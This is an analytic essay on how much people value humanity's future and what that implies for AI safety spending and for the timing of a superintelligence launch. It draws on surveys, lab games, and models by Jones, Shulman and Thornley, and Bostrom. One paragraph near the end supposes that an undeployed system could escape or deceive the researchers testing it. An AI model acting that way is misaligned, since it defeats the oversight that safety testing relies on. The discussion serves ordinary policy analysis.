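Coleman and colleagues found that giving people reasons did little to change how they ranked extinction prevention against other issues. This is compatible with the reminder doubling the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, because the reminder changed their judgement of how bad extinction would be. Someone can accept that extinction would be far worse than they had realised and still rank preventing it behind health care, because a 5% chance feels remote or because they doubt that anything would help. An advocate who persuades people to agree with Parfit may therefore gain little political support.

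Persuading people that the danger is greater might achieve more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) compares an audience at Harvard with AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The median researcher put the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 5%, while the Harvard audience's median answer before the event was between 40% and 60%. A typical American who adopted the audience's estimate would be well past the 30% threshold because of AI alone, without caring any more about future generations. That person might still not put prevention first, since estimates and priorities were only weakly related in 2018.

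### Expecting a short future

Billet, White and colleagues surveyed 1,409 Americans for *End of world beliefs are common* (2026) and found that about a third expect the world to end within their lifetime. They chose Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the exact national share is uncertain.

This figure is compatible with the median estimate of 5%. Matthew Billet told DW that some people take "the end of the world" to mean human extinction, while others take it to mean the collapse of civilisation or its transformation, sometimes into a utopia. A median also doesn't show the extreme answers, such as those of the 13% in the 2018 survey who thought extinction within a century was at least as likely as not.

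People who expect humanity to have a short future can seem to care little about later generations. Imagine that Clara cares as much about every later generation as about her own, but thinks that each generation has an even chance of being the last. For her, the next three generations have chances of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 of existing. If she weights benefits by how likely they are to reach anyone, she gives those generations the same weights that Anna gives them because she cares less about later generations. An economist couldn't tell from the two women's choices between present and future benefits which of them cared less.

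Their answers would differ if a policy could make extinction less likely. Suppose it cut each generation's chance of being the last from one half to one quarter. Clara would then expect three future generations on average instead of one. She gives them all full weight, so she gains the equivalent of two generations. If Anna shares Clara's beliefs about the risk, she gains the equivalent of only about a quarter of a generation, because she also discounts future generations. Clara should therefore be willing to pay more than seven times as much for the policy.

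*The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, concludes from a mathematical model that the risk of extinction always makes people more impatient. The risk of one's own death has a weaker effect, because people who care about their children can provide for them, whereas extinction leaves nobody to provide for.

These expectations may also have affected the answers to Parfit's comparison. Respondents who think the world will end in 40 years would believe that extinction today destroys only 40 years of future, so they would have little reason to find it uniquely bad. In the reminder, respondents read that humanity might have a long future, and in the description of a very good future, they read that it would. A survey could distinguish Clara from Anna by asking people how long they expect humanity to last, and then how much they would care about later generations if those generations did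 exist.

Billet disputes the assumption that people who expect the world to end have stopped caring. He and his colleagues randomly assigned each participant one kind of global risk, such as nuclear war, pandemics or unregulated AI. Participants who thought the end was near considered the risk more severe and were more willing to support extreme action against it. Such action included spending a massive part of the national budget on the problem or imposing martial law (Petrova, 2026, *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*). Participants who thought a divine force would bring about the end were less supportive of extreme action.

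In UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now*, Billet says of people who expect the end soon, "They care deeply." But people who think the world will end in their lifetime have their own lives to protect, so their support for drastic measures is weak evidence that they care about anyone born later. People who believe God decides when the world ends may oppose prevention because they think it futile, however much they care about their descendants.

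It is also unclear how seriously people take such beliefs. Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Dreaming of the end of the world* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from May 2012 in which one in seven people around the world said that the end was near, and 8% expected it that December, when the Mayan calendar reset. Few of them seem to have acted on this belief, for example by taking out large loans they expected never to repay. Such loosely held beliefs might still influence people's answers to a survey about the year 2500, where being wrong has no consequences for them.

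## What people's behaviour shows about their concern for the future

It costs nothing to tell a survey that future generations matter, so Barnett looks at what people do instead. He has made the argument in several online discussions, one of them about Bostrom's paper on when to build superintelligence. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People who cared strongly about humanity's long-term future would make costly choices to protect it.
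2. Few people make such choices. They save little for anyone beyond their own children, give little to charity, have fewer children than earlier generations had, and put cheap fuel ahead of the climate.
3. Their concern for humanity's future is therefore weak compared with their concern for themselves and their living relatives, which is obvious from how they spend their money.

Barnett accepts that most people have some concern for humanity's future. But he thinks this concern would have to be very strong to outweigh interests such as avoiding Alzheimer's disease or keeping their parents alive. He adds that survey evidence is consistent with his view, since most of Schubert and colleagues' respondents did not find extinction uniquely bad.

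One critic thinks that people's concern for "the future of humanity" is strong, though not coherent. The critic doesn't claim that people care as much about future people as about the living, or that they think much about future people's welfare. As evidence, the critic predicts that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily. Someone could be horrified by that prospect and still never spend any money to prevent it. In that case, their concern may be strong in some situations and weak in others, and their behaviour as a saver or a parent may be a poor guide to how they would vote. But a politician can also express horror without giving anything up, so that response can't establish that the concern is strong.

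### What one person's money can buy

Humanity's survival is a public good, because everyone benefits from it, including people who paid nothing towards it. Another of Barnett's critics drew on this point to argue that people spend their money on other things, however much they want humanity to survive, because they reasonably expect to have almost no influence on whether it does.

Suppose a country of 100 million adults could lower the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points with a $10 billion programme, or $100 per adult, and a smaller budget would lower the risk proportionally less. Dana, one of these adults, values humanity's future, apart from her own life and her family's, at $500,000. She would therefore pay up to $500 to lower the chance of losing that future by 0.1 percentage points.

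| What happens | Cost to Dana | Reduction in risk | Value to Dana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana donates and nobody else does | $100 | 1 in 100 billion | $0.000005 |
| Everyone pays a tax | $100 | 1 in 1,000 | $500 |

Dana keeps her $100 when the choice is hers alone, but votes for the tax when everyone has to pay it. An economist who saw only that she donated nothing could conclude that she values humanity's future at less than $10 trillion, which is true of almost everyone. If she had voted against the tax, the economist could conclude that she values it at less than $100,000.

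Few people give anything to prevent extinction, and this does count against the idea that many hold one extreme view. Someone who accepted Bostrom's figure of 10 million billion future lives, and cared about each of them as much as about a living stranger, would value a one in 100 billion chance of saving them as highly as saving 100,000 strangers. That person would donate at once, so few people can both hold this view and have done the calculation.

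### Savings, children and emissions

Barnett argues that if people cared deeply about future generations, they would save a huge part of their income for them. Savings are better evidence than donations in one respect, because parents can leave money to their own children and ensure that nobody else gets it. This advantage applies only to near descendants, because someone in the tenth generation may have about 1,000 ancestors alive today, each of whom could rely on the others to save.

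People may also expect their descendants to be richer than they are. A farmer in 1800 who went hungry to leave money to the people of today would have been giving to people richer than himself. Money in a bank also does little to prevent extinction. Barnett's critic similarly argues that if people had saved much more in earlier centuries, humanity would probably be no more likely to survive now.

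Birth rates are even weaker evidence. Families have become smaller partly because people have contraception, women have careers, homes are expensive and couples settle down later. Families were much larger in 1800, but that doesn't mean people then cared several times as much about the year 2300. A couple who stop at one child so they can pay for a good education may care a lot about the next generation. Low birth rates do suggest that most people don't strongly want many descendants, but they can still want humanity to continue.

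Climate policy is harder to explain away, because governments can make everyone contribute. Barnett pointed out that emissions have kept rising through decades of debate. The critic who called people's concern strong replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and hundreds of years ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom sided with Barnett on this question, noting that governments spend much less on such things than on amenities for the living and leave later generations large debts.

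These facts show that governments favour the living, but not how much voters care about the future. No country can stop climate change alone, so voters may want a stable climate and still doubt that a particular tax will help deliver it.

### Doubting that the benefits will come

Political scientists Alan Jacobs and Scott Matthews tested whether people oppose policies with distant benefits because they care less about the distant future or because they doubt the benefits will arrive. For *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), they surveyed Americans in two waves in 2008 about an imaginary reform of Social Security, the public pension programme. Participants read that the programme would one day run short of money, forcing large tax rises and benefit cuts, and that smaller sacrifices now would prevent this. The researchers randomly varied how far away the shortage was.

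*Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (2013) reports that support for the reform was nearly 20 percent higher when the shortage was 5 years away than when it was 40 years away. But the delay mattered only to people with little trust in government. Telling participants that the reform would be easy to carry out also made the delay matter less. The researchers found little sign that people were less supportive of later benefits because they were impatient or expected to be dead by then.

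The evidence about trust is only correlational, because nobody can assign people to trust their government, and those who do may also differ in other ways, such as how closely they check the figures. At the interest rate the pension programme assumes, the benefit after 40 years would have to be about 17 times the benefit after 5 years to give the same return. In the main comparison, however, the benefit was the same size at every delay, so anyone who was equally happy with a 5-year and a 40-year delay was either extremely patient or not doing the calculation.

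The reassurance was randomly assigned, which makes it better evidence, but it changed people's beliefs very little. *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), an early draft, reports that in the first wave, with 1,067 participants, it raised confidence in the reform by just 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Among those who read that the shortage was 40 years away, the median participant still expected it in 20. Another survey experiment, in which policies paid off only after several elections, also found that people are not very impatient, but it found that trust made no difference to how much the delay mattered.

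Even 40 years is within the lifetime of many respondents and nearly all their children. Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues asked about later generations in a 2019 survey of people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China, reported in *How much do we value future generations* (2020). Most respondents said they cared about future generations and would accept a lower standard of living so that people could live better in the future. But not all of them supported policies to reduce global warming or the national debt. Support depended strongly on political trust, partly because people with more trust had more confidence in the policies.

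Distrust can also be an excuse, since someone who doesn't want to pay may find it more comfortable to say the government would waste the money. *The Probabilistic Price of Life Across Time* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2024) examined this possibility in six studies with 5,095 Americans. In two of them, participants chose between a 50% chance of saving one person alive today and some chance of saving people in the future. The researchers varied the second chance from 0 to 100% to find where each participant switched. The table gives the average chance of saving future people at which participants considered the two options equally good.

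| Years ahead | Chance of saving one future person | Chance of saving ten future people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.4% | 51.8% |
| 1,000 | 60.1% | 56.6% |
| 10,000 | 62.1% | 60.5% |
| 100,000 | 65.5% | 62.7% |

If a 58.4% chance of saving someone in a century is as good as a 50% chance of saving someone now, the later life has about 86% of the weight of the present one (50 divided by 58.4). Cropper and colleagues' median respondent gave the later life one forty-fourth of the weight, but many of the respondents expected technology to save the later victims anyway. Doubt about whether future people would need saving may therefore explain much of the steep discounting in older surveys. It can't explain all of it, because people still tended to favour saving someone now when the chances of success were equal.

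The second column of results is a reason not to take the 86% literally. Participants wanted almost as high a chance of saving ten future people as of saving one, although saving ten should be much more attractive. By the same arithmetic, each of ten people living a century from now has only about 10% of the weight of a person alive today. People seem to have reacted to the percentages and largely ignored the number of lives. The averages also include only participants with a clear switching point at all four dates, which excluded about two thirds of the sample in the study with one future person. Anyone who always chose the present would have been excluded.

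In three further studies, Law and colleagues tested whether doubt reduces concern or whether people with little concern adopt doubt as an excuse. Their experiments suggest that doubt does reduce concern for at least some people. People who felt more certain that action would help the future expressed more obligation to future people and more support for policies that benefit them.

### A resource passed from group to group

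Laboratory games can show what people do when real money is at stake and they know exactly what their restraint would achieve. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues had people play in groups of five, called generations. The first group received a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20 to exchange for money. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing. After each group there was an 80% chance that another would follow.

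Later groups could not reward or punish earlier ones, so a selfish player would take all 20 units. But 68% of players took 10 or fewer. Even so, only 4 of the 18 pools survived to a second group, and none reached a fourth. In most groups, a minority had exhausted the pool by taking too much.

The researchers then started 20 more pools in which each member voted on how much everyone should take. The median of the five votes applied to the whole group. All 20 pools survived until the game ended.

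A simplified calculation shows why the voting rule matters so much. Suppose that 68% of players always choose 10 units and the others always choose 20. When players decide separately, a single member who takes 20 pushes the total to 60, so the pool survives only if all five show restraint. The chance of that is 0.68⁵, or about 15%. Under the voting rule, three restrained members are enough, so the same mix of players has an 81% chance of preserving the pool.

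Voting also made people more generous. The share who chose 10 units or fewer rose from 68% to 88%, which raises the chance in the simplified calculation to nearly 99%. Hauser and colleagues think many players are willing to sacrifice something for later groups but don't want to do so in vain while others take too much, a worry that a binding vote removes.

Balmford, Marino and Hauser (2023), in *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous*, repeated the game with 415 people and a stricter limit of 40 units. Groups kept within the limit 17% of the time without voting and 88% of the time with it. The researchers also simulated counting the separate decisions as votes, which raised the survival rate only from 19% to 33%, whereas real voting raised it to 90%. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently once they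 knew the result would bind everyone.

This is the clearest evidence against Barnett's first premise. Researchers assigned people to the two versions at random, so those who voted should have cared about later groups as much as those who decided alone. An observer who saw only the decisions people made alone would have greatly underestimated what people were willing to give up together.

### Why binding votes matter for AI

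Companies that develop AI face a similar problem. If four of five leading companies hold back and the fifth builds a system that nobody can control, the other four have achieved little by holding back. A company's managers may therefore race ahead while sincerely wanting a limit that binds everyone. Similarly, people who use the newest AI models every day may still vote to slow their development, because one customer who stops paying won't slow it.

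A vote does little to preserve the pool unless it binds everyone. In another version of the game, three of the five members had to follow the median vote among themselves, while the other two could take whatever they liked. Hauser and colleagues used the players' decisions to simulate 15 generations, and only 1.5% of pools lasted that long, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five. A national law that leaves foreign developers free to continue resembles the version in which the vote bound only three members.

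Nobody knows how capable an AI system has to be before it becomes dangerous. Balmford and colleagues tested a similar uncertainty by telling some groups only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units. When those groups voted, they still kept within the true limit of 40 about 85% of the time.

The comparison with AI has limits, though. Voting preserved the pools because most players were already willing to share, and it would have emptied them if most had been selfish. Players also knew that restraint would work, whereas a pause in AI development might not make anyone safer. When a group voted, its members all gave up the same amount, but a dying patient would lose far more from a pause than a healthy student would. Citizens also mostly elect representatives rather than vote on policies directly, and Balmford and colleagues cite an experiment in which electing representatives led to less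 cooperation.

The stakes were also tiny. In the later game, a player who took a fair share gave up 60 cents, and the "future generations" were other people doing paid tasks online. Someone who would give up 60 cents for them might not wait an extra year for a cancer drug for the sake of people born in 2300. The game shows how badly private choices can misrepresent what people would vote for, but not how much they would vote to give up for AI safety.

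People's behaviour may also depend on their beliefs about others. Some players share only if they expect others to, and Americans tend to underestimate how much other Americans care about future generations.

### Generous answers with no price attached

Surveys may overstate people's concern for the future, just as their private choices may understate it. Respondents in the four-country survey said they would accept a lower standard of living, but they didn't have to give anything up to say so. Saying yes is also the respectable answer, since few people like to admit that they would leave their grandchildren worse off. Bostrom warns in a footnote that people may adjust the preferences they express to fit social norms.

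Making people choose between generations helps only a little. The Conversation's *Society actually does want policies that benefit future generations* describes a survey in which 10,000 British adults chose among three health or flood policies. One policy mainly benefited their own generation and another benefited only their children's and grandchildren's. In the early rounds, the third shared the benefits equally, so respondents could avoid favouring any generation. They also didn't have to pay for the policy they chose. The article mentions an American study in which most people shared benefits equally when the question was about generations instead of years, so the wording affects people's answers here as well.

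Researchers have looked for ways to measure patience through choices about money. According to *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys*, the usual questions about patience don't separate dislike of delay from dislike of risk, and they encourage people to give answers that sound respectable. The paper adapts a laboratory method called convex time budgets, in which people divide a sum of money between an earlier and a later date. This can show how patient people are about their own money. It reveals less about their concern for others, because Bogard and colleagues found that generosity to strangers predicts concern for future generations better than patience does.

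### How much of the argument survives

Barnett is right that people's ordinary behaviour shows less concern for humanity's future than for their families. Parents give up sleep, money and careers for their children, but hardly anyone makes such sacrifices for the world in 2300. He is also right that most people aren't longtermists. If they thought the distant future mattered more than everything else, their donations and votes would probably show some sign of it.

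Barnett's conclusion that people's concern for humanity is weak goes further than this evidence allows. A parent who pays for a child's operation can expect it to help that child, while someone who gives the same sum to prevent extinction can expect almost no effect. People would therefore choose the operation whether their concern for humanity was weak or strong. A fair comparison would offer them two public policies that cost the same and were equally likely to work, one for their living relatives and one for later generations. Most people would probably still choose the policy for their relatives, given how much they favour relatives in other experiments, but how strongly they would prefer it is unknown.

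Even if he is right about that comparison, his case for faster AI needs further support. An AI catastrophe would kill living relatives too, so concern for family is a reason both for and against faster AI. When those reasons are nearly balanced, concern for humanity's future can decide a person's vote, as it did for Maria's neighbour in the introduction.

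## What reducing AI risk is worth to people alive today

Economists can estimate the value in money of reducing AI risk for people alive today, using the method governments already use for road safety and pollution. The results support spending on AI safety even if later generations count for nothing. But counting only people alive today can also favour building advanced AI quickly, if it would let them live much longer.

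### The price of a 1% risk

The method starts from what people will pay for a small reduction in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to lower that risk by one in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life, and US agencies use figures of about $10 million or more.

*How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), applies this figure to AI. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. That is more than the average American income of about $85,000 a year, but it buys protection for all of a person's remaining years. Spread over twenty years, the cost is $5,000 a year, between 5% and 6% of income per head. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave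 up nearly 4% of its GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

The $100,000 is the most a person would pay to remove the whole risk, and money may remove only part of it. In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for a period of years, at the end of which AI may kill everyone. The chance that it does is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, x is the amount spent, and α sets how quickly spending works. In the main case, the risk is 1%, money could remove half of it, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that half. The danger comes after ten years. Each extra dollar achieves less than the one before, and people miss each further dollar of consumption more, so at some point it is best to stop.

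In his main case, Jones calculates that the best budget is 15.8% of GDP a year. It falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, or if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million. He also tried 10 million random combinations of assumptions, with initial risks between 0% and 2%. In 65% of them the best budget was at least 1% of GDP a year, and in 33% it was zero, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. In the published version, Jones still argues that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations count for nothing. These shares depend on the ranges he chose, so the 65% is not a probability that such spending is wise.

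The larger budgets in the January 2025 draft are hard to accept because they cost more than they could possibly gain. By Jones's own estimate, removing all the removable risk in the main case is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP. Jones appears to compare the cost of one year's spending with the safety that ten years of spending would buy. When all ten years of costs are counted, the first dollar in the main case buys only about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best budget is zero unless the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. If the risk is 5%, the median estimate in some surveys of AI researchers, the best budget is about 8% of GDP a year. The best budget would also fall to zero in most of the random combinations where the draft found some spending worthwhile.

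A simpler rule avoids this problem. At $10 million a life, a measure costing $1,000 per person is worth paying for if it lowers everyone's risk of death by at least 0.01 percentage points. Spending 1% of GDP a year for ten years costs about $8,500 per person, so it would have to lower the risk by 0.085 points, or about a twelfth if the risk is 1%. To achieve that, the spending would have to be about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumes in his main case. It may well be that effective, because the first few billion dollars can go to the most promising research, whereas in his formula they are only slightly more useful than the billions that follow. His conclusion about 1% of GDP is therefore plausible, but it depends on a guess about how well safety spending works.

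### Is extinction just many deaths?

In *Existential AI risk*, a published discussion of Jones's work, the economist Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the danger but questions how he values the lives at stake. The value of a statistical life comes from decisions about cars, aircraft and dangerous jobs, none of which threaten everyone at once. To use it, Jones has to assume that losing all human life is exactly as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier points out that this may not match what societies have been willing to pay.

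She tests the assumption on asteroids, which can also destroy a city or a civilisation. She roughly estimates that the United States spent $3 billion to lower the chance of an asteroid wiping out its population by 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. Among 340 million Americans, that reduction prevents about 4,000 deaths on average, at about $0.75 million each. Jones's method would have justified spending ten times as much. The public doesn't seem to be the obstacle to spending more, since 60% of Americans in a 2023 Pew survey wanted asteroid defence to be NASA's highest priority.

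Chevalier offers two explanations. People may really consider extinction less bad than the sum of the deaths, or they may be poor at judging very small probabilities and so put little pressure on politicians. The second seems more likely, because someone who counts only the living should consider extinction as bad as the sum of the deaths, and someone who also cares about humanity's future should consider it worse. There is no obvious reason for a person to pay less to avoid dying in an asteroid impact because everyone else would die too.

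Her other objection is harder to answer. A country that pays for safer roads gets nearly all the benefit, but a country that makes AI safer also protects everyone abroad. Other governments may therefore let the United States pay. If the United States slowed its AI development instead, they might speed theirs up to take the profits. In that case, a price based on what Americans would pay to save American lives is little help in predicting what all countries together will do.

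### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

Shulman and Thornley also count only deaths, but they propose a much smaller budget and assume it achieves more. They define a global catastrophe as a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster that kills at least 5 billion people. Combining the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the three dangers gives a risk of at least 17% over a century, or about 1.85% over a decade if the risk is constant. If the world population is just under 9 billion, an average American would have about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

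Their proposals include research on AI safety, better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, and nuclear arms agreements. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to the United States then follows in four steps:

1. Each American's risk of death falls by five ninths of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
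2. Across 330 million people, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and officials discount it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

About $517 billion of that goes to Americans who are already alive, still more than the package costs. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious figures. They think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

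The reduction in risk is the least well supported of these numbers, because there is no record of past catastrophes to test it against. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but it is still a judgement. Under Jones's main assumptions, $400 billion would lower the risk from AI by only about 0.005 percentage points, a twentieth as much. The two calculations therefore differ in how much they expect safety spending to reduce risk, not in how much they assume people care about the future.

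The case for the AI spending is stronger than the case for the whole package. Shulman and Thornley budget at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance over the decade. They calculate that this would be worth the cost if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or one in 65,000. Even someone who thinks AI safety research will probably fail could therefore support the spending.

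### The smaller role left for longtermism

Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject a strongly longtermist policy because it would demand so much. Under such a policy, governments would cut pensions and medical care to build sealed underground colonies and to pay researchers large salaries not to develop slightly risky technologies.

They also argue that such a policy would add little safety, because the best measures would already have funding under ordinary cost-benefit analysis and each measure tends to make the others less useful. Suppose an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of starting an outbreak this decade, and an outbreak has a 10% chance of ending civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. With nothing else in place, safer laboratories that halve the chance of an outbreak lower the total risk by 0.5 percentage points. If an early warning system has already halved the chance that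 an outbreak ends civilisation, the same laboratories lower the total risk by only 0.25 points.

Some measures, such as refuges from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, would do little for people alive today. Shulman and Thornley think governments should fund these to the extent that citizens are willing to pay for them on moral grounds. As a precedent, they cite the US Department of Justice, which counted what people who don't use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 each a year, refuges could receive $1.65 billion annually. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more, but Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should not press governments to spend more than citizens are willing to pay.

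### When the same premise favours speed

Jones asks how much to spend on safety, assuming that AI will be developed anyway. If AI were delayed instead, people might die whom it could have saved. In earlier work, Jones found that people should accept much larger risks from AI if it would also lower death rates. Bostrom develops that possibility in a February 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, noting that about 170,000 people die every day and that AI far beyond human ability might cure ageing as well as disease.

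Let L₀ be the average number of years that living people have left without such AI, L₁ the number they would have if it succeeded, and p the chance that launching it kills everyone at once. A launch then gives people (1 − p)L₁ years on average, and never launching gives them L₀. The launch increases life expectancy if

(1 − p)L₁ > L₀, or p < 1 − L₀/L₁

Bostrom sets L₀ at 40 years, which is roughly global life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he supposes that medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy is about 1,400 years (1/0.0007). The limit is therefore 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%.

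The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The test also assumes that a life of 1,400 years is 35 times as valuable as one of 40, although Bostrom acknowledges that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately. And it compares launching now only with never launching, so a person who would gain from launching at a 90% risk might still do much better by waiting five years.

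### How long to wait

Bostrom's next model therefore lets the risk fall as safety research advances. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die of other causes in the meantime. If m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400), and r is the rate at which the risk falls, the best moment to launch is when the risk has dropped to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

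Suppose the risk falls by 10% of its current level each year. The formula then gives a limit of about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about 1.9 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, each losing an 81% chance of a very long life. Those deaths would lower the average chance of a very long life by about 2 percentage points, so further waiting would not be worthwhile. The table applies the formula to several starting risks.

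| Yearly fall in risk | Launch once the risk is below | Wait if it starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress often favours launching at once because waiting reduces the risk so little, while very fast progress favours a short wait because the work is soon done. The longest waits come when progress is between these extremes and the starting risk is high. A short wait doesn't always mean a safe launch, since with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, the formula favours launching immediately, despite a 50% chance of killing everyone.

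Bostrom then accounts for some ordinary preferences. People who care less about the later years of their own lives value centuries of extra life less, so they should wait longer to launch. They should wait less if life after a successful launch would also be much better, and longer if they are mildly averse to gambling with their lives. With a 3% discount rate, life twice as good after the launch, and a typical degree of caution, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 8.4 years if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year. If the risk starts at 5%, it is best to launch immediately. If it is 80% and never falls, it is best never to launch.

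### A fast approach and a short pause

All these models assume that superintelligence is ready to launch today. In a more realistic version, Bostrom separates the years before anyone can build it from a deliberate pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of that pause, because researchers could study the actual system, test it under controlled conditions, and use its abilities to help with the work. He supposes that progress is very rapid for some weeks or months, stays fast for about a year, and then slows as researchers run out of problems they can readily solve.

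If so, a month of waiting after the system exists improves safety more than a month of waiting before it does. Bostrom sums up his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, it is best to pause for between a few months and a few years once the system exists, and in several it is also worth speeding up the development that comes first.

Safety tests make the pause more useful. In another version, nobody knows at first how dangerous the system is, and more dangerous systems fail tests more often. Developers then do best by launching early if the system keeps passing and waiting longer if it keeps failing, rather than by fixing a date in advance. Bostrom stresses that the tests are valuable only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

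The advice to hurry depends on the fastest safety progress coming late and on the pause itself being safe. In the model, AI can cause a catastrophe only when someone launches it, so an undeployed superintelligence in a laboratory harms nobody. If such a system could escape or deceive the researchers testing it, some of the danger would come before the pause, and rushing to that point would be much less attractive.

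Progress in ordinary medicine would also weaken the case for hurrying. Bostrom considers a case where people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years might then be no worse for them than waiting less than ten years is now. So if specialised AI can deliver the important cures, as Ralston hopes, even people who care only about those alive today have a reason to be patient.

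Bostrom lists ways a government pause could go wrong, but he does not conclude that governments should reject every pause. A pause might come too early and make people unwilling to pause later, push development towards the military or less careful countries, or become a permanent ban. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up, but he estimates that any current lead is a few months.

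### The old and the young

The averages hide a conflict between people alive today over when to launch, because some expect to live much longer than others. Bostrom's formula uses an average of 40 more years. With ten years instead, and a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, a person should want a launch after about four months, when the risk is 48%. Someone who expects to live sixty more years should want to wait nearly 13 years, until the risk is 13%.

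Bostrom says that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time. Many ethical theories give extra weight to the worst off, which would then favour an earlier launch. A grandmother may want to wait for her grandchildren's sake, but Bostrom thinks such family concerns roughly cancel out, because her grandchildren may want an earlier launch for her sake.

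### Adding a concern for humanity's survival

Bostrom's calculations leave out any wish that humanity should continue. The following illustration, which is not his, adds one. Suppose that each living person values humanity's survival as much as F extra years of their own life, and that humanity survives if nobody launches superintelligence. A launch is then better than never launching if

(1 − p)(L₁ + F) > L₀ + F, or p < 1 − (L₀ + F)/(L₁ + F)

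The same F can go into the timing model. The last two columns of the table assume that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that humanity faces no other threat to its survival during the wait.

| F, in years of life | Highest acceptable risk if the choice is now or never | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 40 | 94% | 9.6 years | 18% |
| 1,400 | 49% | 17 years | 8% |
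| 10,000 | 12% | 35 years | 1.3% |

An F of 40 means that people value humanity's survival as much as all the years they have left. Even this hardly changes the answers, because the prospect of 1,400 years of life outweighs it. Concern for humanity has to be worth more than a thousand years of life before it alters the timing greatly, partly because the potential gain in lifespan is so large. If AI would add only 20 years to each life, an F of 40 would lower the limit from 33% to 20%, and an F of 1,400 would lower it to 1.4%.

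Existing surveys cannot show how large F is. Schubert and colleagues asked people whether extinction is more than twice as bad as losing 80% of humanity. If each person alive has 40 years left to lose, anyone with an F above 24 years should say yes, so a person who says yes could have an F of 25 years or 10,000 years. Polls that find people want AI to slow down don't show the size of F either, because many respondents may fear for their own lives.

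Concern for the future therefore matters less for whether to fund AI safety than for how long to wait before launching. Inexpensive and effective safety research is worth funding even when F is zero, and a larger F only justifies a larger budget. When Jones gave future people a modest weight, the value of survival tripled and the best budget in his main case rose from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. His totals may be too high, but spending is worthwhile in both cases. Waiting is different because people alive today lose years of life to it. The same starting risk can justify waiting nine years or thirty-five, depending on how much people value humanity's survival.

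### Objections and replies

In *full speed ahead*, Häggström attacks Bostrom's decision to leave future people out. Bostrom says that he is taking a person-affecting view and leaving the alternative for later work. Häggström thinks this lets Bostrom publish reckless advice and then deny that it is his. He fears that politicians and AI executives will take Bostrom's conclusions literally.

One participant in the online discussion of Bostrom's paper says the same reasoning would have required earlier generations to gamble everything on a slim hope of immortality. By the simple test, people in 1900 with 40 years left should have accepted a 96% chance of extinction for a 4% chance of living 1,400 years. If they had taken that gamble, probably nobody alive today would have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, that is no loss to us, which many readers will take as a reason to reject the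 view.

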